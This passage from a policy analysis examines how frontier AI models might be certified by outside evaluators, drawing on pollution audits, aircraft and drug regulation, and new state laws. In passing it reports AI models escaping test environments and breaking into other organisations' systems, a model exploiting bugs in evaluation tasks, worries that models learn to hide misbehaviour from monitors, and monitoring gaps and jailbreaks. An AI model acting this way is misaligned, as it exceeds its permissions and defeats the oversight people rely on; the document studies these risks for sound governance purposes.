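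The test was still useful because it indicated how the model might behave if someone defeated the classifiers or stole its weights, or if OpenAI's own staff used a version with fewer restrictions. But it could not establish how often the product on sale would take unauthorised actions. OpenAI could have been right that its safeguards made the product acceptable even if UK AISI was right to be concerned about the model.

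Testing only the finished product would be worse, because a new jailbreak could get past its refusals a week later. A certifier needs results with the safeguards on and off, and must state which results support its conclusion.

### How much access an evaluator needs

More access would let evaluators rule out more dangers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about it, and time.

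Access to the model ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model requests and reads its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. It also allows fine-tuning, or further training on examples the evaluator chooses, which can bring out harmful abilities that ordinary requests miss. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine and alter the model's internal calculations, which may expose abilities the model is hiding.

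The information covers the training data, the tools and settings the model will have when deployed, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. For example, an evaluator who knows that the developer removed virology papers from the training data can check whether the model learned the subject anyway.

The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025. A week is long enough to run existing tests and find obvious problems, but rarely long enough to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The 30-day maximum under Executive Order 14409 would cover 20 business days only if the developer gave officials nearly all of it.

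Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels.

| Level | Model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including training snapshots, versions that don't refuse, and written reasoning | Topics in the training data, main instructions and tools, brief statements on internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
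| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | AL1 plus detailed settings and internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to internal calculations and filters | AL2 plus make-up of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

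The last column matters most for certification. When an evaluator only advises, AL1 or AL2 may be enough. When the release depends on the evaluation, as it would under joint clearance, the proposal points to AL3. But as far as the proposal's designers knew in January, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed frontier model. The week that evaluators had with the two Sonnet models fell short of even AL1. If a law gave an evaluator a veto without better access, the evaluator would have to certify things it could not check.

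The three parts cannot fully replace one another. An evaluator with only a week could make little use of thousands of pages of internal test reports. Some hidden behaviours are very hard to find from a model's answers, even for someone who has read all its training data. More time also has a drawback, because the developer may change the model during the 20 days and release a different version from the one the evaluator tested.

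Deeper access creates security risks, because an evaluator could leak the methods behind a model or learn how to defeat its filters. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, on-site work and confidentiality agreements can keep these risks low, and that developers can already provide AL2. They based their proposed levels on published practice and discussions with experts, but nobody has yet measured how many more dangers evaluators would find at each level.

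### Risks before release

Testing a model at launch cannot prevent harm it does earlier, however much access evaluators have. Developers use their newest models to write code, run experiments and test other models, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. An AI agent working inside the company may be able to access model weights or start a training run. If it acts outside its instructions, it could damage the company or reach other organisations' systems before any certifier has examined it.

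The Hugging Face attack began this way, and Charnock and colleagues list similar failures elsewhere. Anthropic had mistakenly left some of its test computers connected to the internet, and models broke into the systems of three organisations. A Meta model similarly got out of a misconfigured test environment and compromised another company's systems. A release certificate would not have prevented any of these incidents. A developer could also keep a powerful model for its own use and never apply for a certificate.

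Testing only the finished model also may not reveal how training shaped it. During one of Anthropic's training runs, a technical error let the model's private reasoning affect its reward in 8% of episodes. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful for detecting bad intentions. An evaluator who saw only the final model might find nothing wrong, because undesirable behaviour can appear during training and then stop being visible.

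METR had a related concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour and so would probably notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR considered it impossible to tell through ordinary pre-release testing whether good results meant that a model was safer or better at hiding its misbehaviour, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

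### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators that kind of access, usually in the developer's offices. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed that embedded evaluators see about as much as the developer's own risk-assessment staff or senior alignment researchers. The evaluators could test live systems, interview employees, and read incident reports and records of what AI agents had done.

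Under the proposal, evaluators would have at least three tasks. They would check whether the company's monitoring catches harmful behaviour by its AI agents and alerts someone quickly enough. They would test whether agents can escape their restrictions or obtain access they don't need. They would also examine models during training and use for signs of deception, and assess whether the company's methods for preventing it are likely to work on more capable models.

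In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The employee found that changing one setting could exclude an agent's activity from the monitoring, a flaw that METR considered very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's systems. METR also found that Anthropic was not monitoring agents that other agents had started. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours.

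The second trial, at OpenAI in July and August, followed the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned two days on site but needed six. They reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' work, which omitted roughly 10% of the activity. They could not question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The trials are good evidence that embedded evaluators find problems outsiders would miss, but they covered only a small part of each company.

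Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, because developers change their models and monitoring too often for yearly assessments to be enough. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, covering their evidence, their doubts and any advice the developer had not yet followed. The developer could remove sensitive details, but not findings that merely made it look bad.

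Evaluators would report serious findings first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body if the response was inadequate. In exceptional cases they would report to a government body, although this may be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary. None of these steps would let evaluators stop a release, so embedded assessment remains advisory unless a law gives the findings binding consequences.

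Evaluators who stay a long time risk growing close to the people they are assessing. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review the evaluators' findings. Employees may also speak less freely when evaluators are present.

### What developers have agreed to

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded assessments in September. METR's work at Anthropic had begun by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic has created two lower tiers of access for other evaluators. SecureBio,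 a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them under control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The non-profit Transluce describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Its work may come closest to the white-box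 access in AL3, but it resembles technical support more than certification.

Critics consider these terms much narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

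Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but judged that the programme did not meet the September promise. That seems fair, since a stay of six weeks or four months also falls well short of the continuous assessment that Charnock and colleagues recommend. But OpenAI has let outsiders examine unreleased models and training data, which ordinary testing before release would rarely include.

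### Who knows enough to certify

Developers know their own systems best. They have every saved version of the model, the training records and the people who built the safeguards, and they can keep testing for months. Governments may know more about the threat. An intelligence agency can use classified information that it could not share with a company to judge whether a model gives a hostile state a capability it doesn't already have. For cyberattacks, an evaluator with that knowledge could set a more realistic safety standard than the developer could, but would still need the developer to explain how the model's safeguards work.

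Developers and outside evaluators have both made mistakes in testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all failed to contain models during tests they had designed themselves, and Anthropic's incidents went undetected at first. METR's software tasks contained bugs that GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit. Government evaluators have disclosed fewer mistakes, but CAISI's reports are no longer public, so outsiders have little chance of finding any.

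Money limits what governments can check. The AI-assisted analysis of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in computing credits alone, equal to 4% of CAISI's annual budget. Britain's larger institute could afford more such work, but keeping staff continuously at several companies would still leave it fewer people to test new models.

Private evaluators are also scarce. One security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". His employer sells security services, but the objection is reasonable because the METR team has to read a large company's internal records while designing its own tests. METR is also assessing OpenAI, so a weakness in its methods could leave the same gap in both assessments. For now, an evaluator could more credibly certify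 a narrow claim than the safety of a whole model. For example, it could certify that a particular version cannot complete a specified attack within a stated budget.

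## What other industries show about who appoints the certifier

A certifier that knows enough to judge a model may still have reasons to report what its client wants to hear. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares frontier AI with aircraft, medicines and company accounts, where firms do not have the only say on their own products or books. But certifiers in these fields are appointed in very different ways. Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying its aircraft, a public agency reviews medicines, and companies hire the accountants who audit them. The best evidence on how much the method of appointment matters comes from the textile mills of Gujarat in western India.

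### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants and files a report with the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether a different arrangement would make auditors report more honestly.

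The old arrangement had strong formal safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. A market in favorable reports developed anyway. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements they reported.

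The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of the factories at random, assigned each an auditor by lot, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, accuracy also affected pay. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

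The colleges also visited a sample of the factories that had kept the old arrangement. Auditors had reported 7% of these factories above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had reported 73% just below the limit, but the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. But for airborne particles, auditors still put 39% of factories just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more violations under the new one, so better incentives improved the reports even where the auditors stayed the same.

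Average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new arrangement, mainly because the dirtiest factories discharged cleaner water. Part of this difference comes from a few extreme readings in the comparison group, and capping them reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for gross violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one factory in ten. If the regulator had never acted on violations, honest reports might have changed very little.

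Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, though reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. They argue that the changes depended on one another. If factories had kept their choice of auditor, they could still have looked for a lenient one, even with central payment. If nobody had repeated the readings, auditors could have taken the higher fee and invented the numbers, or accepted a bribe.

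Duflo and colleagues caution that other sectors may differ. A large AI evaluator is unlikely to invent results for $200, but conflicts of interest also affect well-paid experts. The researchers cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

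### Boeing's own certifiers

In American aviation, the certifier is even closer to the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each type of aircraft, but the law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's staff. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees could approve work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing selected and paid them, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

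Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents it submitted, and that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it properly. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on members of Boeing's unit.

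The House transportation committee's majority staff were harsher in their September 2020 final report, concluding that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. They also cited a 2016 survey in which 39% of the unit members who replied perceived potential undue pressure.

The FAA kept the formal authority to refuse the aircraft, but much of the real authority had passed to Boeing, as Aghion and Tirole would expect when one side has most of the information. Outside certifiers might have faced less pressure than Boeing's employees did, but they would still have needed a full account of MCAS, and appointing them independently would not by itself have given them one.

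These investigations cover one disaster, so they cannot show how often delegation fails. American airlines had an excellent safety record during many years of delegated certification, and the FAA would need far more engineers to do all the checking itself. Congress kept delegation after the crashes, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve new members of company certification units like Boeing's.

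Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed the FAA as a model for AI. In an essay quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), he wrote that the release of models that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". A qualified third party would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Anthropic's accompanying framework would have each developer hire at least one evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would publish its disagreements with the developer's risk report, which would make a weak review easier to spot. But if the developer can choose a different evaluator next time, the evaluator may still be influenced by the hope of being rehired.

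### The drug regulator's veto

An American company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approval regulation, which combines compulsory testing with a veto based on the results. The company runs and pays for the trials, and the FDA follows them and reviews the data. The company cannot take the drug to a different reviewer.

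The FDA's power to reject a drug affects companies long before the agency decides. The agency probably demands stronger evidence than companies would demand of themselves, so companies run more tests and follow the methods it prefers. They also want to keep its trust, because every new drug needs approval and new drugs usually earn more than old ones. AI developers would have a similar motive, because they too depend on regularly releasing new products.

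Drug companies have helped fund the FDA's drug reviews through fees since 1992, so a regulator can take an industry's money without letting each company choose who assesses it. In return, the FDA agreed to target dates for its decisions. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to run into serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market and severe new warnings.

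FDA staff disputed the data, but a later study led by Carpenter (2012) found a similar pattern. Neither study could assign deadlines at random, and drugs whose reviews run up to the deadline may be riskier to begin with. Still, a rushed reviewer could plausibly miss things. The FDA did not have to approve a drug when time ran out, so a rule that released an AI model automatically after 30 days would put more pressure on the evaluator than the FDA's deadlines did.

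### Licensed private certifiers for AI

Several American proposals would leave certification to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the government. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea through three versions. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators that answer to the government for safety results. The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed "private governance", a voluntary arrangement that he compares to bank supervision. Developers that opted in would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

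Fathom's proposal would let certifiers revoke a certificate, which would end the developer's legal protection. The state attorney general could revoke a negligent certifier's licence. The developer would also lose protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Two states have passed laws on independent verification organizations (IVOs). Connecticut will run a pilot with up to five of them. Their certificates will help a company in court but won't fully shield it. California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, along with AB 1405, a companion law on AI auditors.

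California lawmakers weakened SB 813 considerably before passing it. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. A later draft would have created a state commission to write safety standards, but the bill that passed included neither provision.

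Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors gain and lose IVO status. An IVO must be free of the developer's control. The developer may pay it at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. No developer has to use an IVO before releasing a model, and in a lawsuit over harm, the fact that a qualifying audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. California has therefore created a recognised class of assessors without asking them to certify anything, and the developer still chooses the assessor and decides whether to release the model.

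AB 1405 covers a broader group, auditors who check whether an AI system's internal controls comply with state law. From 2029, they must register with the state before selling these audits. People will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove offenders from the register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors may not seek a job with a client while auditing it. An earlier draft would have extended that ban for a year after the audit, which would have done more to discourage auditors from favoring a client they hoped to work for.

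The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 on different grounds. It argued that the state was endorsing IVOs without requiring them to have experience or proven methods, and that companies might feel forced to buy supposedly voluntary audits to protect themselves in court. Its complaint about qualifications is reasonable, since a state designation may impress judges and customers long before anyone knows which IVOs are good.

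The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). The IVOs would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers.

### Would developers choose lenient certifiers?

LawAI, a research group on law and AI, objects that under most of these plans the developer would choose and pay its own certifier. A strict IVO could lose business to a lenient one, as honest auditors presumably did in Gujarat.

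Supporters of IVOs reply that the government would license them. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke a licence when an IVO's work "does not hold up in the field". But Gujarat's auditors also needed a certificate and could lose it for false reporting. Under the old arrangement, nobody regularly repeated their measurements. Similarly, SB 813 lists grounds for suspending an IVO, including conflicts of interest and failure to follow standards, but does not require the state to repeat any of the IVO's tests. Its ban on payment by result would not have stopped a Gujarati factory from hiring a different auditor the next year.

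Supporters also expect competition to raise standards. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* predicts "a race to the top" as IVOs develop better evaluations. Whether that happens depends on what developers and their customers want from a certificate. Hospitals and banks may prefer a model with a demanding certificate, if they can tell which certificates are demanding. A developer that mainly wants legal protection will prefer a certificate that is cheap and easy to get. Gujarat's auditors competed hard, and their fees fell below the cost of doing the work.

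Liability could make developers care more about accurate certification, depending on how the law treats a certificate. A developer that must pay for any harm wants its certifier to find problems before release. If a certificate protects the developer in court, an undiscovered problem costs it less. SB 813's final wording is better than the original draft in this respect because a court can consider how thorough an audit was, so a superficial audit may give the developer little protection.

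The strongest argument for IVOs is expertise. Governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, and private evaluators can often pay more and adapt their methods faster. This is a good reason to use private evaluators, but not to let developers choose their own. In Gujarat, qualified private auditors did much better work when someone other than the companies they audited assigned and paid them. A public body could likewise collect fees from developers and assign each one an evaluator from a list of qualified ones.

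LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance, under which an insurer that misjudged a model would lose its own money. It compares this to fire insurance, where a company that insures a whole street has more reason than any one homeowner to protect all the houses on it. Developers might still look for a lenient insurer, but leniency would cost the insurer more than it costs an auditor. The risk is also hard to price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Frontier developers are few and could open their records to an insurer, but a pandemic could still cost far more than any insurer can pay.

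### Research centres as assessors

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed using assessors that developers neither choose nor pay. The Defense Department would designate some federally funded research centres to assess models under Executive Order 14409. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already work on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies involved and have secure facilities, and limits on outside work keep them from depending on developers' money.

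Under the proposal, the agencies would keep the final decision. This division of roles comes from FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and officials authorise its use. The proposal would also let outsiders catch mistakes in the NSA director's designations.

An extra assessor takes time and money, though the Federation thinks this is manageable because the centres already have contracts and staff. But the centres depend on the government, so they may be more willing to challenge a developer than an agency that wants early use of a model or is hostile to the developer. They would also only help decide whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, and the developer would still be free to release it.

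| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's ordinary audits | Factory | Factory | State regulator, on penalties |
| Gujarat's experimental audits | Researchers, by lot | Central pool | State regulator, on penalties |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, for delegated work | Boeing | FAA |
| New medicines in the US | The law names the FDA | Taxpayers and companies' fees | FDA |
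| California's SB 813 | Developer, from designated IVOs | Developer | Developer, on release |
| Federation of American Scientists' proposal | Defense Department | Government | Federal agencies, on designation as a covered model |

### Where the comparisons break down

AI has far fewer developers than Gujarat has factories. An audit team there could take on at most 15 factories a year, so a fully booked team that lost one client lost about 7% of its work. A certifier that served five frontier developers equally would lose 20%, so it would have more reason to please each client. But a government can watch five developers much more easily than thousands of factories, and Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works partly because the number of companies is manageable. There are also few qualified AI evaluators, and assigning them at random would achieve little if only two could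 do the job.

A medicine also stays the same after approval, whereas a developer may change a model's weights, safeguards or tools every few weeks. The FDA approves an identifiable molecule, but an AI regulator would first have to define what it was approving. Carpenter and Ezell count this among the main reasons a general licensing agency for AI could not simply copy the FDA. They add that drug trials are hard to hide because hospitals, professional bodies and regulators all know about them. A developer, however, can test or use a model internally without anyone outside noticing.

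Gujarat's colleges could repeat an auditor's reading because both used the same standard method to measure the same pollutant. AI evaluators have no such method for most dangers. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, so two honest evaluators could disagree widely. Paying evaluators to agree might only encourage them to use the same flawed test. A regulator could still check simpler things, such as whether a certifier ran the tests it reported and whether another team gets the same scores.

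Drug reviewers also have long experience of what can go wrong, such as strain on the liver, and established ways to measure the damage. Many side effects are common enough to appear in a trial. By contrast, the worst harms from AI may have no precedent, and some, such as an epidemic, could spread far beyond the people who used the model.

This makes it hard to judge certifiers by their results. Suppose a careless IVO clears five models a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. After five years, there is a 78% chance that none of its 25 models has caused a disaster and that its record looks perfect. Revoking its licence after a disaster would be too late to prevent the harm.

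A better check would be to test the certifiers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which an overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A government could ask developers to build models with hidden dangerous abilities and see which IVOs find them. This would measure how well certifiers detect dangers somebody has already imagined, and would work only if the certifiers could not tell a planted case from a real one.

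## What changes when evaluators publish their findings

Even an excellent certifier may have no effect on a release if it reports privately, because the developer can ignore its findings. Public warnings are harder to ignore, so an evaluator that publishes may influence releases without having a veto. Some of that influence may eventually lead to regulation.

### From a warning to a statute

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can guide a novice through an attack on a hospital's network. If the evaluator tells only the developer, nobody else can act on the finding. Publishing it lets hospitals choose another model and insurers charge the developer more for cover. Legislators can ask why the model went on sale, and a court hearing a victim's claim can see that the developer knew of the danger.

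A developer that expects reactions to an evaluator's published findings will weigh them before each launch. It may begin to seek the evaluator's agreement first, which would make that agreement a condition of release in practice, though not in law. The developer will soon want protection against mistaken reports, such as advance notice, access to the evidence and a right of appeal. Legislators may also ask who gave the evaluator so much power, and both concerns create pressure for a statute.

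| Step | Kind of claim | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A private finding informs the developer | Descriptive | An evaluator with enough access to find something |
| A public finding lets others judge the release | Causal | A named model and version, a stated safety bar, and readers who can understand the result in time to use it |
| Ignoring the finding becomes costly | Causal | Customers with alternatives, insurers that adjust their prices, or courts and officials willing to act |
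| The evaluator's view works as a condition of release | Causal | Costs that outweigh the gain from launching, and that the developer foresees |
| Pressure follows for due process and a statute | Causal | People with a grievance, and a legislature able to respond |

Each causal step is plausible, but the argument depends on all four. If each step had an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones had, all four would happen only 41% of the time.

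Some benefits of sharing safety findings don't require publication. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers report safety information to government. Independent experts and other developers that contribute reports would also receive information about risks and safeguards. Only government would receive commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models. Officials could use the reports to design better rules, and developers could learn from one another's failures. But a hospital choosing a model would not see a confidential report, so it could not use the findings to put pressure on the developer. The proposal also covers only developers' reports about themselves, so it supports only part of the case for publishing an outside evaluator's findings.

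### A worked example

Suppose a release is worth 100 to a developer. An evaluator's private warning implies an expected loss of 60 from lawsuits, repairs and angry customers. The developer still expects to gain 40, so it launches. If the evaluator publishes the warning, the developer loses a further 50 in sales, insurance and political trouble. Launching would now leave it 10 worse off, so it holds the model back.

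The developer could also improve the safeguards. Suppose this costs 60 in work and delay, reduces the expected loss from 60 to 10, and leaves the evaluator with nothing alarming to publish.

| Developer's choice | Payoff if the warning stays private | Payoff if the evaluator publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch the model as it is | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 − 60 − 50 = −10 |
| Improve the safeguards, then launch | 100 − 60 − 10 = 30 | 30 |
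| Hold the model back | 0 | 0 |

The developer launches the model as it is if the warning is private, but improves the safeguards first if the warning is public. The threat of publication can work even when the developer isn't sure that the evaluator will publish. With these figures, improving the safeguards is worthwhile for the developer if the chance of publication is above 20%. If no improvement were possible, the developer would hold the model back only if that chance were above 80%. Publication should therefore lead to better safeguards more often than to cancelled launches.

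The effect disappears if the release is valuable enough. If it were worth 200 and no improvement were possible, the developer would launch and accept the criticism. Publication also does nothing useful if the private loss alone exceeds the value of the release.

A mistaken warning can also do harm. If the developer knows the evaluator is wrong and expects no loss from the supposed danger, it still launches, but publication reduces its gain from 100 to 50. This is a good reason to let developers respond to a report before publication. The example also leaves out harm to everyone else. If outsiders faced no danger and the developer had correctly estimated its own losses, publication would have prevented a worthwhile release.

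### Workplaces and restaurants

The best evidence that publicity changes companies' behaviour comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces with serious violations, generally when the penalty exceeded a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson compared what happened around workplaces with penalties just above the cutoff and just below it. Whether a penalty fell slightly above or below the cutoff was largely luck, so the comparison is close to an experiment.

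After OSHA issued a press release about violations at one workplace, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Injuries also fell. His evidence suggested that employers were mainly worried about how their workers would react.

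These results suggest that publicity can make companies more careful, including those it does not name. A critical report about one AI developer might similarly prompt its rivals to check their own models. Developers might also worry that bad publicity would drive away scarce staff, who can find work elsewhere. But OSHA was publicising violations of a law it could enforce with fines. Johnson's study therefore shows that publicity can strengthen a regulator, but it is weaker evidence about an evaluator that has no legal standard and no power to punish.

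Restaurant hygiene grades are a more troubled example. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced grades, which restaurants displayed where customers could see them. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), used inspection scores, sales-tax data and hospital records to compare restaurants and areas before and after the change. Inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. For years, this was a standard example of disclosure protecting the public.

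*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), by Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, used better hospital data and records of reported illnesses and found that the health effect did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced its grades, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Other southern counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement.

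Their criticism weakens the claim that the grades made people safer, but it doesn't settle whether customers paid attention to them. AI evaluators could have the same problem if developers learned to do well on published tests without reducing the danger. A disclosure scheme needs a measure of success besides the scores it publishes, and for rare catastrophes there may be no such measure.

### What evaluators have published about AI

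The American and British institutes published their first joint reports on named models in late 2024. They had tested the models before release, but customers could read the results only afterwards. Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, and the institutes published their report on 19 November. OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December, and the report followed on 18 December.

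The reports described their findings as preliminary and noted that time and resources had been limited. They did not declare either model safe to release, and they mostly compared each model with earlier ones rather than measuring it against a safety bar. In the American institute's tests, for example, o1 solved 45% of 40 cyber challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. These results showed that o1 was better at these tasks, but not whether it was too dangerous to release.

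The more worrying result in the Sonnet report was that testers could routinely get around the model's built-in safeguards, a weakness researchers had also found in other models. Anthropic kept Sonnet on sale, though it did not necessarily ignore the institutes. Sonnet was far less capable than the models of 2026, so the harm it could do may have been small. But the report did not specify how strong the safeguards had to be, so outsiders had no agreed standard by which to criticise the company.

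In May 2024, UK AISI published results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple. Policymakers could learn about the state of the technology from these results, but customers could not use them to compare products. By July 2026, UK AISI was publishing cyber results for named models, including the openly available GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It has also published named results for closed models such as Mythos Preview.

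Private partners can also publish their findings. Scale AI tested about 30 frontier models on the chemistry benchmark it built with the American center. FedScoop reported that the models answered about half the questions correctly and that the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale AI kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them, which shows that evaluators can publish scores without releasing the questions.

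### Developers' influence over the reports

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access may have to accept limits on what it can publish. When METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text because METR had received sensitive information. METR noted that no other report then on its website had needed such approval. Publication terms also vary among the embedded assessments of late 2026. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, while Apollo may disclose that OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

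It is reasonable to give a developer the right to review a report for trade secrets, and the review can also catch factual errors. A right to approve the whole report is much stronger. In the worked example, a developer that could block enough critical reports to keep the chance of publication below 20% would have no reason to improve its safeguards, even if it couldn't block them all.

Charnock and colleagues would let developers remove sensitive details but not embarrassing findings. Someone other than the developer would have to decide which is which, because a company could plausibly call almost any weakness in its safeguards sensitive, at least until it had fixed the weakness.

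Developers also influence how readers first encounter a finding, because they choose how to summarise outside evaluators' findings in the system card, which usually appears on launch day, when interest is greatest. An evaluator that publishes weeks later has to correct an impression that customers and journalists have already formed. If the evaluator published its own summary at the same time as the system card, readers could compare the two.

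### The unpublished American framework

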